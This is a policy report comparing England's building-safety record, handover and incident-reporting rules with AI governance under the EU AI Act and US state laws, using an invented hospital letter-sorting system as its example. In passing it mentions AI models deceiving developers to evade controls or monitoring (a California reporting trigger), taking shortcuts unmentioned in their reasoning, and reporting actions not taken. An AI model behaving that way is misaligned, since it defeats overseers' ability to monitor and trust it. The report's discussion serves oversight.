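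Compute is easy to measure, and a company can calculate it in advance, but it reflects the effort behind a change more than the effect. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study for the Commission by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), considers such proxies and the more direct method of comparing the model's abilities or individual answers before and after the change. This comparison would be a better basis for a safety record, although regulators would first have to agree on the test questions.

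*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes documenting the whole method of fine-tuning, because test results for one trained version do not carry over to the next. The computing time needed for testing need not be a serious obstacle. For methods like those the paper studied, a full audit took minutes to hours, and getting access to the model was the bigger problem. Regulators could reasonably require every modifier to run a short set of safety tests, and impose heavier duties only on those whose results changed.

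The guidelines may have changed since 2025. In May 2026 the Commission's page still dated them 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown dates guidelines on the same subject to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The later dates could reflect a revised version or a mistake. Companies that rely on the one-third figure should check the current text.

### Approving a plan for future changes

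American medical-device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve routine changes in advance. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with an application to sell a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

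The FDA's approach to planned changes is close to the EU's exemption for them, except that the FDA examines every plan. If a modification fails its acceptance criteria, the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the manufacturer record it and not put it into use, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes.

Suppose the software firm's plan allows it to retrain the letter sorter every six months, and the new version must find at least 38 of 40 urgent letters, or 95%. A version that finds only 90% of urgent letters in the long run still has a 22% chance of passing, because 40 letters are too few to reliably distinguish 90% from 95%. If the firm trained four such versions and tested each on fresh letters, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64%. The record should therefore include the failures, because an assessor who sees three failed versions before the successful one will give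 the pass much less weight.

A larger test solves most of the problem. With 400 urgent letters and the same 95% requirement, the weaker version would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. Alenezi recommends defining tests by the highest acceptable chance that an inadequate system will pass. A good plan would include that figure before any retraining began.

The FDA has authorised devices with plans of this kind, so a regulator can review changes before manufacturers make them. But the authorisations are weak evidence that the method works, because they do not show how many planned changes manufacturers went on to make, how many failed, or whether patients were better off with the updated devices.

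### Six changes to the hospital system

The building tiers could work for AI if changes were sorted by their possible effect on the safety argument rather than by how much code or training they involved. This report proposes the sorting below, which has no basis in law. The hospital's safety lead takes the regulator's place because no public body has that role. The lead should not work for the department that wants the change.

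| Change | Weights altered? | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic changes its name, and the firm updates the list of clinics | No | Recordable | The letters still go to the same place |
| The firm retrains the system under an agreed plan, and it passes the tests | Yes | Notifiable | The hospital has already approved the method and the limits |
| The firm widens the filter so that it marks more letters as urgent | No | Notifiable | It should miss fewer urgent letters but may overload the clerks |
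| The firm deletes the instruction "if in doubt, mark as urgent" | No | Major | The test results depended on it |
| The supplier replaces the base model | Yes | Major | None of the earlier tests used the new model |
| The hospital starts using the system for children | No | Major | The test included only one urgent letter about a child |

Two of the three major changes do not alter the weights, while one change that does is only notifiable. Changing the filter is like choosing a ceiling panel with a better fire rating. The hospital should be told, but a change that will probably help should not have to wait weeks for approval. The table also follows the building rule that a change to a design assumption is always major. The firm built the system for adult clinics, so using it for children breaks a design assumption even if nobody edits a file.

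The most serious objection to tiers like these is that many small changes can add up. Suppose the hospital's plan lets the firm release a retrained version if it is no more than one percentage point worse than the last. After eight retrainings in four years, the system could fall from finding 95% of urgent letters to 87%, even though every change was notifiable and passed. With 20 urgent letters a day, it would then miss between two and three a day instead of one. A test with 40 urgent letters could not detect a one-point drop, because each letter counts for 2.5 points.

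Comparing each new version with the one the hospital first approved would prevent most of this. The comparison would need recent letters as well as the original ones, since a system can keep its score on old letters while getting worse at new ones. CERRE suggests a broader remedy for the AI Act, a periodic check on whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification, though it warns that this would raise compliance costs.

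At gateway three, someone outside the project reviews all the changes to a building together. An AI system already in use has no such review unless someone schedules one. The hospital could repeat the full set of tests every year, or after every tenth logged change if that comes sooner.

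## Passing the record to deployers and new owners

A change log helps only people who have access to it. English law specifies which documents must be passed on at each handover of a building. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to share some information with the companies they supply, but it leaves most of the detail to contracts and contains very little about sales and bankruptcies.

### Handing over a building

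The first handover sometimes happens before the building is finished, when one company sells a half-built tower to another. *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* give the departing client 14 days to provide the new client with a copy of the golden thread, enough plans and documents to show what the project involves, and an explanation of how it was managing the work. The departing client must also sign a statement that it fulfilled its duties and that, as far as it knows, the design and the work so far comply with the building regulations. The new client has 28 days to tell the regulator that it has taken over and received these documents. If something is missing, it must explain why, so the regulator learns of the gap while somebody can probably still find the previous client.

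The client gives the record to the accountable person, and to whoever is responsible for fire safety if that is someone else, no later than the day the work ends. The client must preserve the filing structure, including every index and key, and use a format that the recipient can read, keep and update. The recipient then confirms in writing that it can open the files and that they contain enough information to understand, operate and maintain the building and its fire safety systems.

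This receipt improves on the old rules. But a new owner can't easily tell what is missing from the file of a building it has never run, and both sides want the certificate that lets residents move in. If the developer stays on as the tower's landlord, it may even be signing a receipt to itself.

Oddly, a client who takes over a project halfway through is entitled to the old versions of documents, but the owner of the finished building gets only the completion application, its supporting documents, and some operating information on matters such as ventilation.

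Once people live in the building, section 90 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* requires an accountable person who gives up responsibility for all or part of it to pass on the golden thread information they had to keep, and to notify the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable. Failing to do either without a reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. Section 90 itself does not require the new owner to confirm that the record is sufficient, and owners with incomplete records can pass on only what they have.

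These duties apply only when legal responsibility passes to someone else. If an investor buys the company that owns a tower, rather than the tower itself, that company remains the accountable person and no handover is due. This makes legal sense because the files stay where they were, but the staff who understood them may leave soon afterwards. Staff left in this way after the sale of the software firm in the invented hospital example, and a rule copied from section 90 would not have applied to that sale.

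### When the owner runs out of money

During construction, a client that enters certain arrangements with its creditors must tell the Building Safety Regulator within 14 days. An administrator, receiver, liquidator or trustee in bankruptcy must notify the regulator within 14 days of being appointed. For occupied buildings, the accountable person must give the regulator the name and contact details of anyone appointed to such a role. The regulator therefore knows whom to ask for the record before the company ceases to exist. However, an insolvency practitioner who fails to send the notice required during construction commits no offence under the building regulations.

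A liquidator who sells a stalled project has fewer duties under the rules than an ordinary departing client. If no building work has taken place since the liquidator's appointment, the liquidator passes on the golden thread and the project documents but does not have to vouch for the work. If the golden thread is missing, the buyer explains this to the regulator. It would be unreasonable to expect more from an accountant who has never been on the site. But these projects probably have some of the worst records, because a company short of money is likely to stop paying the people who keep them.

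### Secrets in a building's record

Building owners may not want a rival to learn who supplied their cladding or what they paid for it. *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024* let them withhold commercially sensitive information, even from the next owner. The information must not already be public, and it must reveal something such as a price, a supplier's identity, a trade secret or information covered by a non-disclosure agreement. For prices, product plans and the names of customers and suppliers, someone must also have expressly marked the information as confidential, which makes it harder for an owner to claim confidentiality for the first time at the sale.

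An owner cannot, however, withhold anything its successor needs to identify, assess or manage a building safety risk, or to understand how somebody else is managing one. For example, it must disclose what the cladding is made of, though it can keep the price secret. The regulations also list information that nobody can withhold on commercial grounds, including the evacuation strategy, the design approach, complaints, and the lists of fire and structural safety measures.

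Regulation 19 adds that an owner who discloses information as the rules require does not breach any duty of confidence. Without this, an owner who had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a manufacturer would have had to break either the agreement or the law.

How much of the record people can see also depends on who they are. The commercial exception does not apply to the fire service, which can ask in writing for any part of the record. Residents are entitled only to what they need to understand the risks and how the owners manage them, and not to details of how to interfere with a safety device. Separate limits protect personal data.

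The main weakness is that the outgoing owner is the first to judge what matters for safety, and a buyer cannot object to the withholding of a document it doesn't know exists. Requiring the owner to list every withheld document, with a reason for each, would largely solve this. Regulation 17, which contains the commercial exception, does not require such a list.

### What an AI supplier must pass on in the EU

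In the hospital example, the large developer first has to pass information to the software firm. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum that a company building on a general-purpose model should receive. It covers the training data, the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be part of, the acceptable use policies, the licence, the release date, the size and architecture, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to integrate it. The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, available in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, also commits developers that sign it to keeping their documentation up to date.

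An engineer could use this information to connect the model to a product. But the list has no item for test results or known failures, so the developer could fill in every line without mentioning that its evaluations included very little medical text in the hospital's language. This omission fits poorly with the aim of the European Commission's *Recital 101* that companies building on a model have a good understanding of it and its capabilities.

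If the letter sorter were a high-risk system, the firm would have a better claim to the developer's help. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. A small firm can rarely negotiate with a large developer, so a good standard contract would help it a lot. The EU's AI Office can publish voluntary model terms but does not have to. In June 2026, according to CERRE, the office was still drafting its guidelines on these responsibilities.

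Article 25 also determines who becomes responsible when a system changes hands or use. An organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it, putting its own name on it, or changing an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the letter sorter only directed letters to clinics and the hospital began using it to triage emergency patients, the hospital would become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The software firm would no longer be the provider of that system.

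The firm would still have to help, and since the July amendment this explicitly includes providing technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. The hospital should then learn that nearly all the training letters came from adult clinics. However, the firm owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and cautious lawyers will probably put that restriction in every contract.

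The AI Act also protects secrets more than the building rules do. Article 25 preserves intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets when a company hands over to a new provider, with no exception for facts that matter to safety. For supplier agreements, under recital 88, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets. If the software firm asked how much medical text in the hospital's language the developer had used, the developer might refuse, claiming that the composition of its training data was secret. Under the building test, the developer would have to answer if the firm needed the fact to manage a risk, but it is unclear whether it would have to under the AI Act.

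### Companies that do not know each other

Suppliers and providers can only sign agreements if they deal with each other directly. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines cases where they don't. A company might buy access to a model through a cloud service and have no contract with the model's developer. An AI agent, which can take actions and use other software, might call an outside search engine. The search company would not know that its service had become part of a high-risk system, and the system's provider could not realistically sign a written agreement with every website the agent might visit.

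Schnurr recommends passing information along the supply chain. The provider of the high-risk system would deal only with its direct suppliers, and each of those would get what it needed from its own suppliers. This is far more practical than asking a small software firm to track down everyone involved, but information can be lost at each step. If each of three companies in a row passes on 80% of what it received, the last customer gets 51% and may not know the rest exists.

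The paper would also require suppliers to provide information only if they had a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless their own conduct showed that they had accepted such uses. (Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series of papers.) Schnurr is right that an unlimited duty could overwhelm suppliers with speculative requests. But the developer of the base model often has no contract with the final provider, so its help would depend on the terms of contracts further up the chain, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 contains little about those.

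A more useful proposal sorts information by how sensitive it is. A supplier would publish general facts about its product, share test results and similar details with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material, such as unfixed security flaws, only to a regulator or a trusted third party. The third party could tell the customer whether the supplier's precautions were adequate without revealing the details. Companies can already arrange this by contract. However, giving the material to a regulator instead of the customer probably would not satisfy Article 25, because the supplier owes this duty to the customer.

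### What deployers owe their suppliers

Only the people who use a system know some of the most important facts about it. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* sets out. It must also monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The organisation must also keep any automatic system logs it controls, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

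The hospital's booking clerks know that nobody reads the routine letters on busy days, but these duties would not reliably bring that to the firm's attention. If the firm's instructions said that a clerk must read every letter, the hospital would be ignoring them, but it would not clearly have to tell the firm until a patient was harmed or somebody saw a risk in the system itself. The logs would not help much, because they record what the software did, not whether a clerk read the letter. A contract could fill this gap with little effort by requiring the hospital to send the firm a short monthly report of how many letters were sorted, corrected and left unread.

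### Sales, mergers and bankruptcies in AI

The AI Act has no general equivalent of section 90. If a buyer acquires a high-risk product and puts its own name on it, the buyer becomes the provider and the seller must cooperate. If the buyer acquires the whole company, as in the hospital example, the provider stays the same and Article 25 requires no handover. The company must still have its technical documentation, but nobody has to check that the new management can find or understand it.

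A merger between two hospitals could cause similar trouble on the deployer's side. The new trust might inherit two letter sorters but only one set of logs, and there might be no one left who remembered why the first hospital had ruled out using its system for children. The new trust would still have to follow the instructions for use, even though they might have been lost.

Bankruptcy puts the record at greater risk. Article 18 of the Act requires each member state to decide how a bankrupt provider's documentation will remain available to the authorities. This preserves access for regulators but not for the hospital, and it covers only high-risk systems. No one appears to have a duty to warn the AI authorities or customers when a provider becomes insolvent. A liquidator would probably try to sell the model's weights, but might see little value in the test records and stop paying for the server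 that held them.

Customers can protect themselves with an escrow agreement, which is common in the software trade. The firm deposits a copy of its files with an independent company, which releases them to the customer if the firm fails. The hospital could ask the firm to include the safety record in the deposit, along with the fine-tuned weights if the base model's licence allows it. Escrow does not help with a base model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the firm has no copy of those weights to deposit.

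### How much survives the journey

Nobody has measured how often safety information gets from an AI developer to the final user. The nearest evidence concerns copyright notices, which many open-source licences require anyone redistributing a work to keep. A notice is usually only a line or two long, so keeping it is about the easiest documentation task.

Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to a public program that loads the model. Only 23 of 1,015 datasets and 132 of 4,077 models had both the full text of a common permissive licence and a notice naming the copyright holder. The team then searched for the same notice further down the chain, ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters.

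| Link | Links or programs checked | Notice survived |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 58 | 16 (28%) |
| Model to program | 2,104 | 121 (6%) |
| Either source to program | 2,227 | 142 (6%) |
| Both dataset and model to program | 27 | 12 (44%) |

The dataset figure is based on so few links that the true rate could be anywhere between about 18% and 40%. The model figure is more reliable, but it may exaggerate the problem. Many of these programs probably download the model when they run instead of including a copy, and their developers may assume that the notice comes with it. A search for exact wording would also miss rephrased notices.

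The audit shows that attaching a legal condition to a file does not ensure that even one sentence stays with it. Safety warnings may disappear at a different rate, since a developer who ignores a copyright line might still read a warning about children.

The public programs did much better, with 74% having both a licence text and a notice. Jewitt and colleagues think this is partly because developers on GitHub, which hosts the programs, conventionally put the licence in its own file at the top of the project. On Hugging Face, developers usually just choose a licence label for the model card. If that is right, a fixed place for the safety record might help more than another instruction to pass it on.

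Laufer and colleagues measured how much model cards shrink from one generation to the next. They built family trees from the links that developers declare on Hugging Face, and compared each model with the one it came from. Where both had a card, the earlier model's was about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

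A short model card can be adequate if it links to the original and explains what changed, but the licence changes are harder to excuse. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 cases in which one model was derived from another, mostly towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires developers to give recipients a copy of its terms and forbids certain uses. Models derived from Gemma that changed licence most often switched to one without these limits, so the next user might never learn of them.

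### Open-weight models

A company that hosts its own model knows who its customers are and can write to them when it finds a fault. The developer of an open-weight model often can't, because it doesn't know who has copies. In the family-tree study, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over several generations, but only 18 of them came directly from IBM's model. Such a count doesn't include private copies.

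Open-source models are generally exempt from Annex XII, but Article 25's open-source exemption from supplier agreements does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the law might therefore require a developer to have a written agreement with a software firm it has never heard of. Under Schnurr's reading, the developer would owe the firm nothing without a direct contract. That is more workable, but the firm would have only the information it can find on the download page.

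Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had fields about safety, and 106 had a policy on acceptable use. The number of safety-related words in a card was almost unrelated to the model's popularity, so a buyer cannot assume that a widely used model is well documented.

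Even these figures are probably too high. The researchers counted keywords, and their list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned a model's French-language capabilities would have counted as covering those risks.

A model card's link to a base model doesn't show every other model that influenced the new one. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to score its answers. The new model can pick up the other's behaviour, including when it refuses a request, without sharing any of its weights. Few cards describe this in a standard way, so a later user can't tell where the behaviour came from.

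Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that records these influences, the safety training, the behaviour seen in tests and the known gaps. The card would also carry a warning that the results apply only to one release, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must test it again and update or replace the card. The evidence on fine-tuning supports that warning. But the proposal comes from a position paper, and nobody has yet tested whether people would fill in a form several pages long, or whether the next developer would keep it.

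A receipt like the one for buildings is still partly possible. A website can make users read the safety card and leave an email address before downloading, which would give the developer a list of people to warn. The list would miss anyone who got the files elsewhere, and some users would give false addresses. The developer could also put the card in the same folder as the weights and include its hash in the signed list, so a careful recipient would notice if somebody had removed the card.

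The developer needs a permanent public page listing each version and its known faults, including those discovered later. Users would have to check this page themselves, whereas the building rule requires the person giving up the record to deliver it. This is reasonable for open-weight models because only the user knows that the copy exists. The first company to put such a model into a product should therefore take charge of the record, roughly as a new client does when taking over a half-built tower. It should save everything the developer published, note the date and the hash, and write down what it could not find out.

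### A minimum handover file for the hospital

No law prescribes the file below. Its secrecy test comes from the building rules. The software firm may withhold a commercial secret unless the hospital needs it to identify, assess or manage a risk to patients. Anyone with a duty to manage the system's safety, including a new owner, may see everything that is not confidential.

| Item | Entry for the letter sorter | What may stay confidential | Who may inspect the confidential part |
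|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Release number; hashes of the weights, instructions and filters; name and version of the base model | Nothing | – |
| Training data | Nearly all letters from adult clinics; dates; languages; the developer's account of its own data | The letters, which contain patient data | Authorised firm staff; data protection authority |
| Tests | Full conditions and results for the 400 letters, including failed versions | The test letters, so that nobody trains on them | Independent assessor |
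| Instructions and filters | What each does, and every line that the test results depend on | The rest of the wording | Independent assessor; regulator |
| Safety case | Claims, evidence and assumptions, such as a clerk reading every routine letter on the day it arrives | Nothing | – |
| Change log | Each change, its reason, its tier and the tests before and after | Prices and product plans | Nobody, unless they affect safety |
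| Known limits and incidents | Weak evidence for children; any urgent letters missed in use | Patients' names; unfixed security flaws | Those treating the patients; assessor and regulator for flaws |
| Running and stopping | How to switch the system off and sort letters by hand | Passwords | Named hospital staff |
| Rights and contacts | Licences, support dates, escrow terms and a named person at each company | Prices | The hospital's purchasing staff |
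| Gaps and withheld items | Questions without answers, who asked them and when; a list of anything withheld, with reasons | Nothing | – |

The entry on instructions is the most likely to cause an argument. The firm may regard the full text as a trade secret, and most of it might not interest the hospital. But the line "if in doubt, mark as urgent" affected the test results, so the hospital has to know about it. If they disagree about another line, the contract should let an independent assessor read it and decide.

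The last row matters most for the base model. The firm should ask the developer how much medical text in the hospital's language its tests included. If the developer refuses to answer, the firm records the question and the refusal, so the hospital knows it needs to test the system on its own letters. The hospital might not realise this if the file left the subject out.

The file should pass to the hospital before the system goes live, and again whenever the firm, the hospital or the product changes hands, including through a sale of shares. Each time, the recipient should sign a receipt like the one for buildings. A signature shows little if the signer has only opened the folder, so the hospital could first give the file to a member of staff who had not worked on the project and ask them which patients the test left out, what has to happen to a letter marked routine, and who can switch the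 system off on a Sunday. If that person can't find the answers, the hospital should not sign until the firm has supplied them or listed them as gaps.

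## Reporting incidents and adding them to the record

A handover file contains only what its writers knew at the time, and people find many faults later, while a building is under construction or an AI system is in use. English law requires the people in charge of a higher-risk building to report dangerous faults to the regulator and to put a copy of each construction report in the golden thread. AI laws mostly require a report only after harm has happened, and do little to ensure that a warning reaches other users of the same model.

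### Reporting a dangerous fault in a building

Regulations 32 to 37 of *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* cover the construction phase. The principal contractor and principal designer must set up a reporting system before construction begins. Every designer and contractor, and anyone else who visits the site periodically, must be able to use it. The principal contractor must also arrange regular inspections of the work, and the principal designer must do the same for the designs, so the system does not rely entirely on people choosing to report problems.

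They are looking for "safety occurrences", which are incidents or situations that affect the building's structure or fire safety and meet the "risk condition". A problem meets this condition if, left unfixed, it would probably endanger the lives of a significant number of people, or expose them to serious injury, once the building was in use. A problem can qualify even if nobody has been injured, and the regulations do not say how many people count as a significant number.

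A flawed design counts as a reportable occurrence even if nobody has built that part yet. The regulator's guidance, *Submitting mandatory occurrence notices and reports*, gives the example of a team that discovers during construction that somebody miscalculated the load points in the plans. The team must report the error and also apply for a major change to correct it. But the duty to report starts only when construction does, so a designer who finds the same error earlier can correct the drawing without reporting it. If faulty software caused the error, other designers who use that software may never hear about it.

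A principal contractor or principal designer who becomes aware of an occurrence must notify the regulator without undue delay and send a written report within 10 days. The day of discovery counts as the first day, so the written report on a fault discovered on 1 March is due by 10 March. The report must describe the occurrence, the risk and any measures taken. The client then adds a copy to the golden thread as soon as practicable.

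A fault must be reported even if it is repaired at once, although the guidance exempts minor problems that a contractor corrects in ongoing work. A principal contractor or designer that fails to report has a defence if it reasonably believed that the other had already done so. Both firms could assume this and leave the regulator with no report, so the guidance tells each to obtain a copy of the other's report.

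For occupied buildings, *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Management of Safety Risks etc) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023) place a similar duty on accountable persons. Residents must be able to report problems to them. According to the guidance on *Operating a mandatory occurrence reporting system*, the accountable person must report a resident's complaint to the regulator if it meets the threshold. The duty is narrower than the one during construction because it covers structural failure and the spread of fire but not every fire safety problem. A fault in the fire alarms might therefore need a report during construction but not once the building is occupied.

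### Legal protection for the report

A contractor that reports a missing fire barrier may be admitting an offence. Regulation 33(4) therefore prevents prosecutors from using the information in a report as evidence against the person who provided it, with four exceptions. Prosecutors can use it if the person is on trial for failing to report, for giving the regulator false or misleading information, or for perverting the course of justice. They can also use it if the person gives evidence in court that contradicts the report and their own side brings up the report.

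This protection is narrow. It applies only in criminal proceedings, so leaseholders could still rely on the report in a claim for the cost of repairs. It covers only the person who provided the information, so a contractor's report could be evidence against the designer. The regulator can still take enforcement action, and prosecutors can still open up the wall and prove the fault themselves. Reporting is free, but an honest report may still be expensive because the regulator charges for investigations.

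The best argument for the protection is that the law compels people to report. Without the protection, a firm would have to supply evidence against itself, and many firms would persuade themselves that a fault fell just below the threshold. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, list five conditions for a good reporting culture, set out in 1997 by James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. They are indemnity against disciplinary proceedings, confidentiality, separation between the body that collects reports and the regulator, quick and useful feedback, and ease of reporting. Regulation 33(4) provides only limited indemnity, and reports go straight to the regulator rather than to a separate body.

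The argument against it is that a firm could knowingly install dangerous materials, confess in a report, and keep that confession out of its own trial. Victims would find this hard to accept. But prosecutors probably lose less than it seems, because without the report they might never have known where to look, and they can still use the faulty wall as evidence.

In an AI case, investigators may have no physical structure to inspect, and most of the evidence may be in the company's own files. A law that copied regulation 33(4) should therefore protect the report but not the logs and test results that existed before anyone wrote it.

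England also has a voluntary scheme that meets more of Reason's conditions. *How voluntary occurrence reporting helps us learn and improve* explains that anyone can report a problem in any type of building, that the scheme is completely separate from enforcement, and that it publishes anonymous reports on a website called CROSS for the rest of the industry. A junior engineer who is afraid to contact the regulator might report to this scheme instead.

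### How many reports the regulator receives

The regulator received 1,178 mandatory reports in 2024/25, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025*. About 60% concerned the spread of fire and 34% structural failure. The regulator selected 332 for investigation, and the investigations it had completed led to enforcement in 21 cases.

The Building Safety Regulator told Parliament in written evidence that 13,075 higher-risk buildings were registered in August 2025. That is about one report a year for every 11 buildings, although some reports may concern buildings still under construction and so not yet registered.

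There seems to be no official estimate of how many occurrences go unreported, but two figures suggest the number could be large. Residents raised about 1,300 safety concerns with the regulator in the same year, more than the total number of mandatory reports, and over 300 led to a full investigation. By August 2025, the regulator had assessed 346 applications for building assessment certificates and refused 268. A few of the owners had not considered structural failure at all, and an owner that has never looked for a risk is unlikely to report it. The regulator started with the tallest buildings and those with known risk factors, so the refusal rate may be lower for other buildings.

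### What AI laws require

AI reporting laws differ in what counts as an incident and in how quickly a company must report it. The first row shows the building rule for comparison.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building regulation 33, since October 2023 | Likely risk of death or serious injury to a significant number of people | Notice without undue delay; report within 10 days | Building Safety Regulator | Annual totals |
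| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority; the AI Office for some systems | No general duty to publish reports |
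| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | The same harms; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
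| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the expected start date for the Article 73 rules. Because the July 2026 amendment delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027. The amendment also requires providers supervised only by the AI Office to report directly to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

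Article 73 is narrower where other laws already require incident reports. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that financial companies must file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. A similar limit applies to medical devices. If the letter sorter in the hospital example counted as a medical device, the software firm would report a patient's death under medical device law instead.

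For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists updates every four weeks after the first report until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This is better than the single report in the building rules because the cause of an AI failure may take months to establish.

The biggest difference is that the EU definition requires the incident to have led to harm, directly or indirectly. If a clerk found a sick child's letter in the routine pile before the child was harmed, Article 73 would not require a report, although the same fault might harm another child the next day. The building rule would require a report before anyone was hurt, but only if the fault endangered a significant number of people. A good AI rule would combine the two by requiring a report of serious danger to even one person.

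California's law has one reporting trigger that does not depend on injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU's rules have already caused disagreement about which incidents must be reported. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubted that the AI Act required the report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concluded that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be. The code's list of incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition does not mention them, so a breach that causes no other listed harm is a difficult case.

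A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident should report it, as OpenAI did, but a reporting duty is weak if it depends on the company's goodwill. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this questioning as the first test of whether the EU will enforce its AI rules.

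No official count of AI incident reports appears to be public yet. California's first annual summary should provide one, but a total alone will not show whether companies that file few reports have safe models or are bad at noticing failures.

### Logs for an investigation

Someone has to connect a harm to an AI system before anyone can report it as an AI failure. Suppose a family doctor writes to a hospital about a six-year-old who has been limping for three weeks, is always tired and bruises easily. Together, these symptoms can be signs of leukaemia. The hospital's AI system for sorting referrals was trained on data from adult clinics, so it marks the letter as routine and books physiotherapy. The clerks are busy that day, and none of them reads the letter. Nine weeks later, the child arrives in the emergency department, seriously ill.

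The doctors there may not know that software sorted the letter. To find out what happened, the hospital needs an event log, an automatic record of what the system did and when. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep one throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer.

Article 12 gives the purposes of logging, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but for most systems it does not list what to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, for which logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

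A system that acts through tools needs a longer log, because it can answer correctly and then do the wrong thing, or report an action it did not take. The letter sorter's log might look like this (the entries are invented).

| Time | Event | Entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09.14.02 | Letter arrives | Reference number and hash of the letter | Which letter the system read, and whether anyone has altered it since |
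| 09.14.03 | System starts | Release 2.3; hashes of the weights, instructions and filters | Whether the recorded test results apply |
| 09.14.05 | Model answers | "Routine, physiotherapy" | Where the first mistake occurred |
| 09.14.06 | System sends a request to the appointment system | Next routine appointment, using the booking account | What the system tried to do, and with whose permission |
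| 09.14.07 | Appointment system replies | Booked for 11 weeks later | What actually happened |
| 17.30.00 | End-of-day check | No member of staff has opened the letter | That the second safeguard failed |

The last entry is easy to forget because it records that something did not happen. Ordinary software logs record actions, so the hospital would have to set up a daily check for unopened letters. The check would find letters that nobody had read, but it would miss any that a clerk had opened without reading properly.

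If the model writes out its reasoning, the log should include that too. But an investigator should trust the record of the system's actions more, since Google's training mistake showed that a model can take shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning.

The hospital also has to preserve the system itself. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The safest course is to save a copy of the faulty version, stop using it for the affected patients, and work on the repair separately, even though an engineer's natural reaction to a dangerous fault is to fix it immediately.

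### Logs and privacy

A detailed log of a medical system can easily become a second set of patient records, with weaker protection than the originals. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. But investigators cannot know in advance which details will matter.

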